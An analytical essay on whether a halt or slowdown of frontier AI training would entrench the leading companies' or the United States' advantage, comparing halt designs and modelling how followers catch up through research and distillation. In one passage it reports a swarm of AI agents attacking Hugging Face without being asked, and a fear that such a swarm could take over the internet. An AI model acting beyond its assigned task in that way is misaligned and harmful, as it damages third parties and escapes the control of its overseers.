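# Whether a halt to frontier AI development would lock in the current leaders' advantage

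## The lock-in charge and what a halt would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these systems, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Researchers have argued for years that these companies are making their systems more powerful faster than anyone is learning to keep them safe. Some have called for a halt, meaning an enforced stop to training AI systems more capable than an agreed level. Most proposals would leave existing systems in use. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies began to call for a slowdown, though not a halt.

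Critics who make the lock-in charge argue that a halt would turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one. When training stops, the company with the best model keeps that model, along with its chips, staff and customers, while its rivals lose the chance to overtake it by building something better. Some suspect that this is why the leading companies are enthusiastic about a halt. A second version of the charge concerns a leading country rather than a company. Whether either version holds depends a good deal on what a halt would stop.

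### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters. At the start the numbers are random and the model is useless. Developers train it by having it predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and adjusting the numbers after each mistake so that later predictions improve. Further training on tasks and feedback turns the model into an assistant that can answer questions or write software. The finished weights are a file that the company can copy onto as many machines as it can afford.

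Inference is running a finished model for its users. Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and the same chips can often do either job. A developer pays for training before it has anything to sell, but pays for inference with each answer.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation by a chip. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in real use, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take a thousand of them about twelve days.

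Better methods can substitute for more chips, which is why some proposals restrict research as well as training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A single invention can save more than that. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A halt that limited only the number of operations would therefore let AI abilities keep improving, and they would improve faster the more research continued.

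A halt of the usual kind stops large training runs and some of the research. Companies can keep running their existing models on the chips they already own, and can seek new customers for those models. Lawyers call this kind of exemption for what already exists grandfathering.

The line between stopping training and allowing inference was clearer in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues meant their agreement to take effect before anyone built an AI that could automate AI research, and warned that once such a system existed, governments would have to control inference too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, says this automation has begun. He attributes a drastic speeding-up of progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If a leading company's existing models do much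 of its research, a halt that leaves them running also leaves the company much of its research capacity, unless the limits on research cover work that models do.

### Three designs

Proposals for a halt differ in whom they stop and at what level, and those differences largely determine what happens to the gap between a leader (the company or state with the most capable AI) and a follower.

Under a freeze in place, everyone stops where they are and the gap stays the same. Critics of a halt often seem to have this design in mind. The nearest example in the current debate is a proposal in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume,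 as slowly as it safely could, only if China seemed determined to keep racing. If the pause bound every American developer, it would freeze American companies in their present order. Chinese companies could meanwhile keep going, so the pause would hold back the United States, which leads, but not China.

Under a common cap, nobody may go above a set level, but followers may rise to it. The most detailed example is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities. Smaller runs would need neither.

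To make this enforceable, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips would take about two years to reach the banned level. The draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier, but exempts work on particular applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the research ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

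The draft combines a cap on training with a good deal of grandfathering. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, both above the limit. Both are open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run. A closed model above the limit would stay with its owner, and no follower could train an equal by the same methods. Better algorithms would reduce this advantage. At the threefold yearly rate of improvement, a run equivalent to DeepSeek-R1's would fit under the limit in about fifteen months, and Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. But the research ban they propose is meant to stop such progress, so a follower could advance about as far as the methods known on the starting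 day would allow.

Even so, Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. This would be an unexpected drawback for a plan that locked in the current leaders, so it is some evidence that a cap would tend to erode a lead rather than freeze it in place.

Leader-only pacing binds the most advanced developers and leaves those behind them free to advance. It slows development rather than halting it, and it is close to what some companies now propose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with a "speed limit" on the use of AI to improve AI. After building a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to enhance future frontier models. A developer well behind the frontier would presumably have no such model, so the wait would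 not apply to it.

Anthropic has taken a smaller version of this step alone. It will try a 14-day wait, and it has delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues projected that the 60-to-90-day wait, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would set it back two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks their projection understates this effect a little. These projections have wide error bars, but the delays are small compared with a lead of several months, so a follower would gain little from them.

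### How the charge became live

Calls for a pause go back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, and Amodei writes that the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

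By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies thought that slowing down might soon make sense. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. It did not ask for the tools to be used yet. The signatories reasoned that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow down together. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

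Amodei went further on 12 September. Besides the acceleration, he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like that of an employee, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

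His rivals agreed surprisingly quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to match the commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

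President Donald Trump refused, telling reporters in Ireland on 13 September that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way. The next day he dismissed the companies' warnings as a hoax, and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". His former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", the use of rules to protect the companies that help to write them. In an NPR report on 23 September, critics said that a freeze would make large firms larger.

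The measures that followed were modest. The White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China and an accord on superintelligence, in which it advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei's second essay set out proposals for legislation and Anthropic's own small delays, and stated that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". As of early December 2026, no government had imposed a halt. The closest thing to an official stop that year came in June, before the slowdown debate, when the White House banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks under export-control law because it feared that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Unlike a halt to development, the ban took finished models out of use but allowed training to continue.

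### Companies, states and the right comparison

The charge about companies is that if a halt keeps newer firms from building better models, the leading companies may keep customers they would otherwise have lost. The critics in NPR's report went further and claimed that the large firms would grow. Even if they didn't grow, a halt could still preserve them at their present size.

The United States and China make opposite accusations about a slowdown. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic has likewise argued, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. China's foreign ministry called the September appeals fearmongering, and TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes its spokesman as saying that confrontation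 and malicious competition serve "no one's interests". Trump complained of the reverse of lock-in, that slowing down would let China catch up. He has a point if the United States slows down without China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. A worldwide freeze in place, by contrast, would preserve the American lead.

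Most states have no frontier developer and use other countries' systems. They have no lead to lose under any of these designs, and they worry about depending on whoever has one.

Testing either version of the charge requires comparing a future with the halt to one in which development continues. A halt locks in the leaders' advantage if its rules or conditions keep the gap between leader and follower wider, or make it last longer, than continued development would. Showing that the leaders stay ahead during a halt is not enough, because they might also stay ahead, or pull further away, without one. Nor should a halt be judged by whether it produces equality, since continued development does not produce it either.

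Suppose a follower is six months behind when a freeze in place begins, and the freeze lasts two years. If the follower would have stayed six months behind anyway, the freeze doesn't change the gap in capability. If the leader's models would have sped up its research until the gap reached a year, the freeze helps the follower. But if the follower would have caught up within the two years, the freeze prevents it from doing so, and the lock-in charge is correct. Under a common cap at the leader's level, the follower could spend the two years catching up. Income needs a separate comparison, because a company can lose its technical lead and still keep its customers.

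Continuing development also carries whatever danger a halt would have averted. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Extinction would cost the follower as much as the leader. Someone who accepts such a figure could reasonably prefer a halt that widened the gap somewhat, provided that it removed much of the danger. Someone who thinks, as Trump does, that a takeover by machines is not going to happen has no such reason to accept a wider gap. People who fear catastrophe also disagree about how much time would help. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

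## How the gap between leader and follower moves, with a halt and without one

Comparing a halt with continued development requires an account of how a follower gains on a leader. The economist Li Gan gives a simple one in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies how long two rival powers could keep up an agreement to pause frontier AI. His account is part of a game that models when such an agreement would benefit both powers.

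In Gan's model, the follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the passage of knowledge from the leader through papers, published models, staff moves and copying of outputs. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, *δ*. If the gap is *G*, the follower advances by *a* + *δG* each month. It therefore advances faster when it is further behind, and relies mostly on its own research once it has nearly caught up.

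### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Suppose the leader stops and the follower carries on. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

This means that the quantity G + a/δ falls at a constant proportional rate, δ. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months:

G(t) + a/δ = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt)

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time, T*:

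T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, diffusion was contributing four times as much as the follower's own research.

The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the follower had been keeping pace, both were advancing by a + δG₀ a month, so the raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which is close to 1 when there is little diffusion and rises without limit as u grows. A follower that learns nothing from the leader catches up in exactly the time it was behind, but one that depends on the leader takes longer, because a halted leader produces nothing new to copy and the follower slows down as less remains to be copied.

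If the raw lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Then δ is ln(4.9)/12, or about 0.13, so diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month. Diffusion's share of the follower's progress is u/(1 + u), or about 80%. If one unit of capability is what the leader used to achieve in a month, the follower starts 6 units behind and gains 1 unit a month, with 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research.

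| Months since the leader stopped | Gap (units) | Follower's monthly progress (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the leader stops alone, the follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. The leader therefore stays ahead for a year, but for the second half of that year its lead is less than a third of its original size.

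### The gap under each design, and with no halt

A leader that keeps moving adds its own speed, v, to the gap each month, while the follower takes away a + δG. The gap drifts towards the level at which these cancel out:

G* = (v − a) / δ

At the leader's old speed of 1, this comes to 6 units, which is why the gap was steady before the halt. The next table applies the same numbers to the three halt designs and to continued development.

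| Scenario | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Common cap at the leader's level | 0 | 0 |
| Common cap 2 units below the leader's best model, which it keeps | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Leader-only pacing, leader at half speed | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| No halt, speeds unchanged | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| No halt, leader doubles its speed | 12.0 | 13.2 |

If the leader would otherwise have doubled its speed, a freeze in place keeps the gap from growing toward a limit of 13.5 units, about 2.3 times as wide.

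The follower loses from a freeze only if it would otherwise have gained ground. In Gan's model, it can overtake a leader that keeps going only if its own research is faster than the leader's total progress, because diffusion stops once the two are level. A follower that does a fifth of the leader's work by itself has no prospect of this, but close rivals do. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro with the top score in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March. The margins were about a point, well within measurement error, but companies this close clearly can pass one another. A freeze in place would fix their order on the day it began, so the lock-in objection is more convincing for the leading American companies than for the United States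 and China.

Under a common cap, the follower closes the gap, but how quickly depends on what else the halt restricts. A ban on research, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, would reduce a and probably δ as well. Halving both would double the catch-up time to 24 months. If the ban ended the follower's own research and left only copying, the follower would never fully catch up, but it would be only 1.2 units behind after a year. Grandfathering would lock in part of the lead. If the leader may keep a model 2 units above the cap, the follower reaches the cap in about six months and then stays 2 units behind for as long as the halt lasts.

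If only the leader slows down, the gap narrows but doesn't necessarily close. At half speed, the leader's lead shrinks towards 2.2 units but never disappears. The leader would have to drop below a fifth of its old speed to be at risk, and at a tenth the follower would overtake it after about 16 months. In Gan's more detailed version of the model, the leader could slow down even more. It could cut the share of its compute that goes to research from 50% to about 0.86% and still stay in front, because quadrupling research compute only doubles progress and the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability.

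Slowing the leader also slows the follower, because the follower has less to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as a reason for the United States to regulate its own companies even without an agreement with China. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse American algorithms to steal.

### Months and capability

In the last row of the table, the leader doubles its speed to 2 units a month and the gap grows from 6 units to 13.5. In time, however, the follower's lag grows only from 6 months to 6.75, because a faster leader also gives the follower more to copy. Gan's equation implies that a steady lag can never exceed 1/δ, about 7.5 months in the example, however fast the leader goes.

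So a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference between the two systems grows. In Gan's full-speed scenario, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the second half of that distance takes the last three months. A follower three months behind when the leader reached the end would still have half the distance to go.

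The outcome also depends on whether the follower's research speeds up. If AI doubles the speed of both, the gap settles at 12 units and the lag stays at exactly six months. If only the leader speeds up, a later halt takes longer to close the gap. Once the gap has reached 13.5 units, a follower would need about 17 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, up from 12.

### A mutual pause while chips accumulate

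In the simple model, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Gan also fits a version in which research speeds up as compute grows and models improve. In this version, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. If the follower again starts six months behind with a catch-up time of 12 months, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

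In this version, both countries stop developing AI but keep installing chips. Neither model improves, so the gap stays the same. But the follower would have more chips if it broke the agreement, so it would catch up faster. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year, and 5.74 months after two.

Gan repeats the exercise for followers that depend less on the leader. All of them start six months behind.

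| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start of the pause (months) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| None | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| None, and the leader's compute | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

A follower that had the leader's compute and did not depend on diffusion would catch up in 4.4 months, just over a third of the time the first follower needs. During a halt, it is therefore misleading to judge a rival by how far behind its models are.

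Gan wrote this as a warning about enforcement, because each side has less and less time to react if the other cheats. It also matters for lock-in. A freeze in place that lets everyone keep buying chips preserves the leader's better model but shortens the time others would need to match it. If the freeze also stopped chip purchases, the 12 months would not shrink.

A follower that catches up with a paused leader could still lose the race, though. Gan considers a follower that develops secretly from the first day while the leader pauses for 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front and its own research is slow.

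### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured a or δ. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which wrote in August 2026 that the American lead seemed to be about four to eight months. Its staff estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The 80% share for diffusion is calculated from these informed judgements, so it isn't evidence that they are right.

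The share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is also very sensitive to the lead. With the catch-up time held at 12 months, Gan finds that a raw lead of four months would imply a share of 94%, and a lead of eight months 58%. Scher and colleagues estimate a catch-up time of about six months, which, combined with a six-month lead, would imply no diffusion and a follower whose own research was as fast as the leader's. Such a follower would lose much more from a freeze, since a little extra money or a few good ideas could otherwise put it ahead.

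Gan calls his calibration illustrative. He also assumes that diffusion closes a constant share of the gap, which is a simplification because companies can slow diffusion by publishing less or guarding their models better.

### What the measured lags show

Epoch AI has the best-documented figure for the lag between American and Chinese models. On its index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

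CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a similar answer when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 came out level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI found that the best American models tend to lead by roughly that much.

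According to DeepSeek's own results, the model performed as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which developers could not have trained on. However, CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

Newspapers more often report the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. The Chinese state owns China Daily, but a more serious problem with all three figures is that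 the percentage gap shrinks when tests become easy. In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99% on one mathematics competition and DeepSeek V4 scored 96%. On a harder task, rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%.

A lag in months is also ambiguous, because companies release models every few weeks or months and a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that one can measure the lag from the leader's next-higher-scoring model or its next-lower-scoring one, or fit smooth lines through both sets of results.

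The size of the lag depends heavily on which leading model you compare against. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, while GPT-5, which scored 150.0, was more than eight months old. The lag could therefore be reported as either five months or more than eight months.

The same problem affects the comparison between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, up from three months in October 2025. But the average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which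 work through a problem before answering, came out. At that rate, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the four-month and eight-month figures disagree less than they seem to.

Gan's figure of six months is in the middle of these measurements. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so the leaders' speed has probably risen a good deal since 2024, yet the lag in months has not obviously grown. This also fits his equation, since the lag should stay stable as the leader speeds up if followers learn a lot from the leader. However, it would also stay stable if the followers' own research had sped up equally. The measurements cover only released models, so the true lag is longer if the leaders have better ones in-house.

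The strongest evidence of fast catch-up came in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the parts of software that users see. In a broader ranking of text answers, it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* repeated his argument.

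On balance, K3 narrowed the gap but did not close it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and probably six. He thought it did better on benchmarks than in practice, and wrote that the lag was shorter in months than before but that "the months are denser now". British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the American tester, cautions that this estimate rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

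### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A follower can use it to learn in weeks what the leader took much longer to work out, and it is probably the most important way that AI capabilities spread between American and Chinese companies.

Most of the accusations of distillation come from American companies. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic that distillation lets Chinese developers stay "right on our heels" despite having fewer chips. Anthropic says these developers create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. The company sells its own models and wants tighter controls on China, so it has reasons to stress the problem.

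Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This establishes that the practice is common, but estimating δ would require knowing how much worse Chinese models would be without it.

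LessWrong contributors tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that this unknown matters more than the current lag. They propose asking what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes distillation, spying, smuggled chips and the help that American models give Chinese researchers.

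This is close to Gan's division between a and δG, but some American help does not fit it neatly. Smuggled chips keep working after the leader stops, and so do American models that Chinese researchers use as assistants. Both are more like the follower's own research, which does not fade as the gap closes. If much of the American help China gets is of this kind, China would catch up with a halted leader in less than Gan's 12 months.

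### Whether racing on would lock in a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) proposes to make the American lead last without a halt. It argues that if the United States and its allies act now, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" by 2028. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and the American lead would still be growing.

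The argument starts from the fact that American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. As AI models do more of the research, companies with the best models and the most chips get further ahead, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have stayed close only through distillation and by evading export controls, either by smuggling chips or renting American ones in data centres abroad. It wants the government to stop both the distillation and the evasion.

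Amodei's account of the acceleration since the summer is some evidence that the leaders' research is speeding up in this way, since he would know what happens at one leading company. If followers could not use equally good models, only the leader would speed up, and the gap in capability would widen, perhaps by a lot.

But a lead of 12 to 24 months would require weaker diffusion. With diffusion as strong as in the example, the lag could not exceed 7.5 months however much the leader accelerated. A chip blockade that slowed only the follower's own research could not push it further either, because even a follower with no research of its own could keep copying. Holding the lag at 12 months with speeds otherwise unchanged would require halving the rate of diffusion, and holding it at 24 months would require cutting that rate by three-quarters. The lag would also take time to grow. If diffusion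 had halved when Anthropic published its paper, the lag would reach only about 10 months by the end of 2027, or about 14 with a cut of three-quarters.

Anthropic's plan does include stopping distillation, and Anthropic notes that distilling a model takes chips too, so export controls could slow diffusion as well as research. The plan is consistent with Gan's model, but it needs export controls and efforts to stop distillation to work much better than they had when Anthropic wrote it. Two months later, the same week Kimi K3 came out, the company was still warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

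The policies may now be starting to work. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reported in November 2026 that new American rules on overseas data centres, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation, were delaying flagship Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months, which in the example would correspond to cutting diffusion by about a third. These forecasts were made a few weeks after the new rules began, and Chinese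 companies have found ways round earlier rules.

Racing also makes theft more valuable. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from able to keep a determined state out of their computers, so China might obtain superhuman systems soon after the Americans built them. Its staff think the United States could have a larger lead at that stage if it slowed down and rushed to improve security than if it went at full speed.

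If the United States and China keep racing, China's lag therefore seems more likely to stay between four and nine months than to stretch to two years, even as the difference in capability grows. A freeze at current levels would not lock China out of a position it was about to reach, and would probably leave it closer in capability than racing would. I would be less confident if Chinese companies relied little on American models, since they might then overtake American ones without a halt.

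The crackdown on distillation would also slow followers' progress during a later halt. In Gan's detailed model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the time a follower needs to catch a stopped leader from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. If a common cap began after several years of successful controls, followers could still reach the leader's level, but they would start further behind and catch up more slowly.

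## Models already built and the customers who use them

Followers can catch up during a halt only if the rules let them build, or at least use, models as good as the leader's. When a halt began, a leading company would still have its released models, any stronger unreleased ones, its paying customers, and the products that the company and its customers had built around the models. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would deliberately let companies keep running services such as existing versions of ChatGPT, because people benefit from them.

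### What a company would keep

The model a company sells is often not the strongest one it has. According to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, a model able to find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. In June the company released a newer model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

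The owner and its government can both use the less restricted version. Goldstein also mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, to conduct offensive cyber operations. A halt that didn't restrict finished models would allow such arrangements to continue. Independent testers would probably miss much of the resulting advantage, because they mostly rank models that are on sale.

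Exempting finished models would also encourage companies to rush. Governments would need months or years to negotiate a halt, and a company that expected one would have good reason to start its largest possible training run before the deadline. It might even train a model in secret afterwards and claim that it was an old one. Anthropic has warned that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, so inspectors would need a way to tell when a model was made. They could record a digital fingerprint of every large model on the first day of the halt, much as Scher and colleagues propose that countries register their large chip clusters within 120 days.

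A finished model can also improve without further training. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting an old AI could make it perform much better on an important test, and their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting. Followers could use the same techniques on their own models, so this wouldn't necessarily widen the gap, but it would keep the leaders' products from becoming outdated.

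Some customers would be slow to leave. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) describes Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, has agreed with Anthropic to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for clients in finance, healthcare and government. Another IT company, DXC, will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. In industries like these, changing supplier can mean testing and approving a whole system again.

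### A cap below the models that exist

Followers could match the leaders' models if the cap is at least as high as the leader's best model. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind would then catch up in about a year.

Scher and colleagues set their cap lower, at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025. They expect models trained with less than this to be safe with current methods, and they want a margin in case methods improve. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. The number must be higher now, and the best closed models probably exceed the cap by much more than DeepSeek-V3 does, although their owners seldom publish their training compute.

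A follower that wanted to match such a model could lawfully train a new one from scratch with up to 10^24 FLOP, or train an existing model further with up to 10^23 FLOP per run. The lower limit applies because the draft treats any training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, the stage in which a developer adapts a model after its basic training. A thousand H100s would do 10^23 FLOP in little more than a day. In either case, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

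Training from scratch could match existing models only if training methods improved. The table shows how long that would take for a run at the compute limit to match a model trained with more compute. It covers the historical rate of improvement, at which the compute needed falls to a third each year, and a slower rate, in case the ban on research only partly worked.

| FLOP used to train the leader's model | If each threefold saving takes one year | If each threefold saving takes three years |
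|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 10^25 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10^26 | 4.2 years | 12.6 years |

If the research ban worked completely, the follower would never catch up by this route. The critics are at least right that a cap below the leaders' existing models forbids others from doing what the leaders have already done.

Adapting an existing model is more promising, because many of the models above the cap are open-weight. Even a company that had never trained a large model could adapt the best of these, which Epoch AI estimates is about four months behind the best closed model. For such a company, a low cap would preserve roughly the gap between closed and open-weight models on the day the cap took effect, plus whatever the leaders had kept unreleased.

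Companies such as DeepSeek would also keep their own models. Because these models already exceed the cap, the companies could not advance further, and the common cap would work much like freezing each company at its current level. Like a freeze, it would protect a lead mainly against close rivals, since they have a realistic chance of overtaking.

I think Scher and colleagues concede too much when they say their plan gives up the American lead. The United States would lose the chance to extend that lead, but its companies would keep the closed models that make up much of it today.

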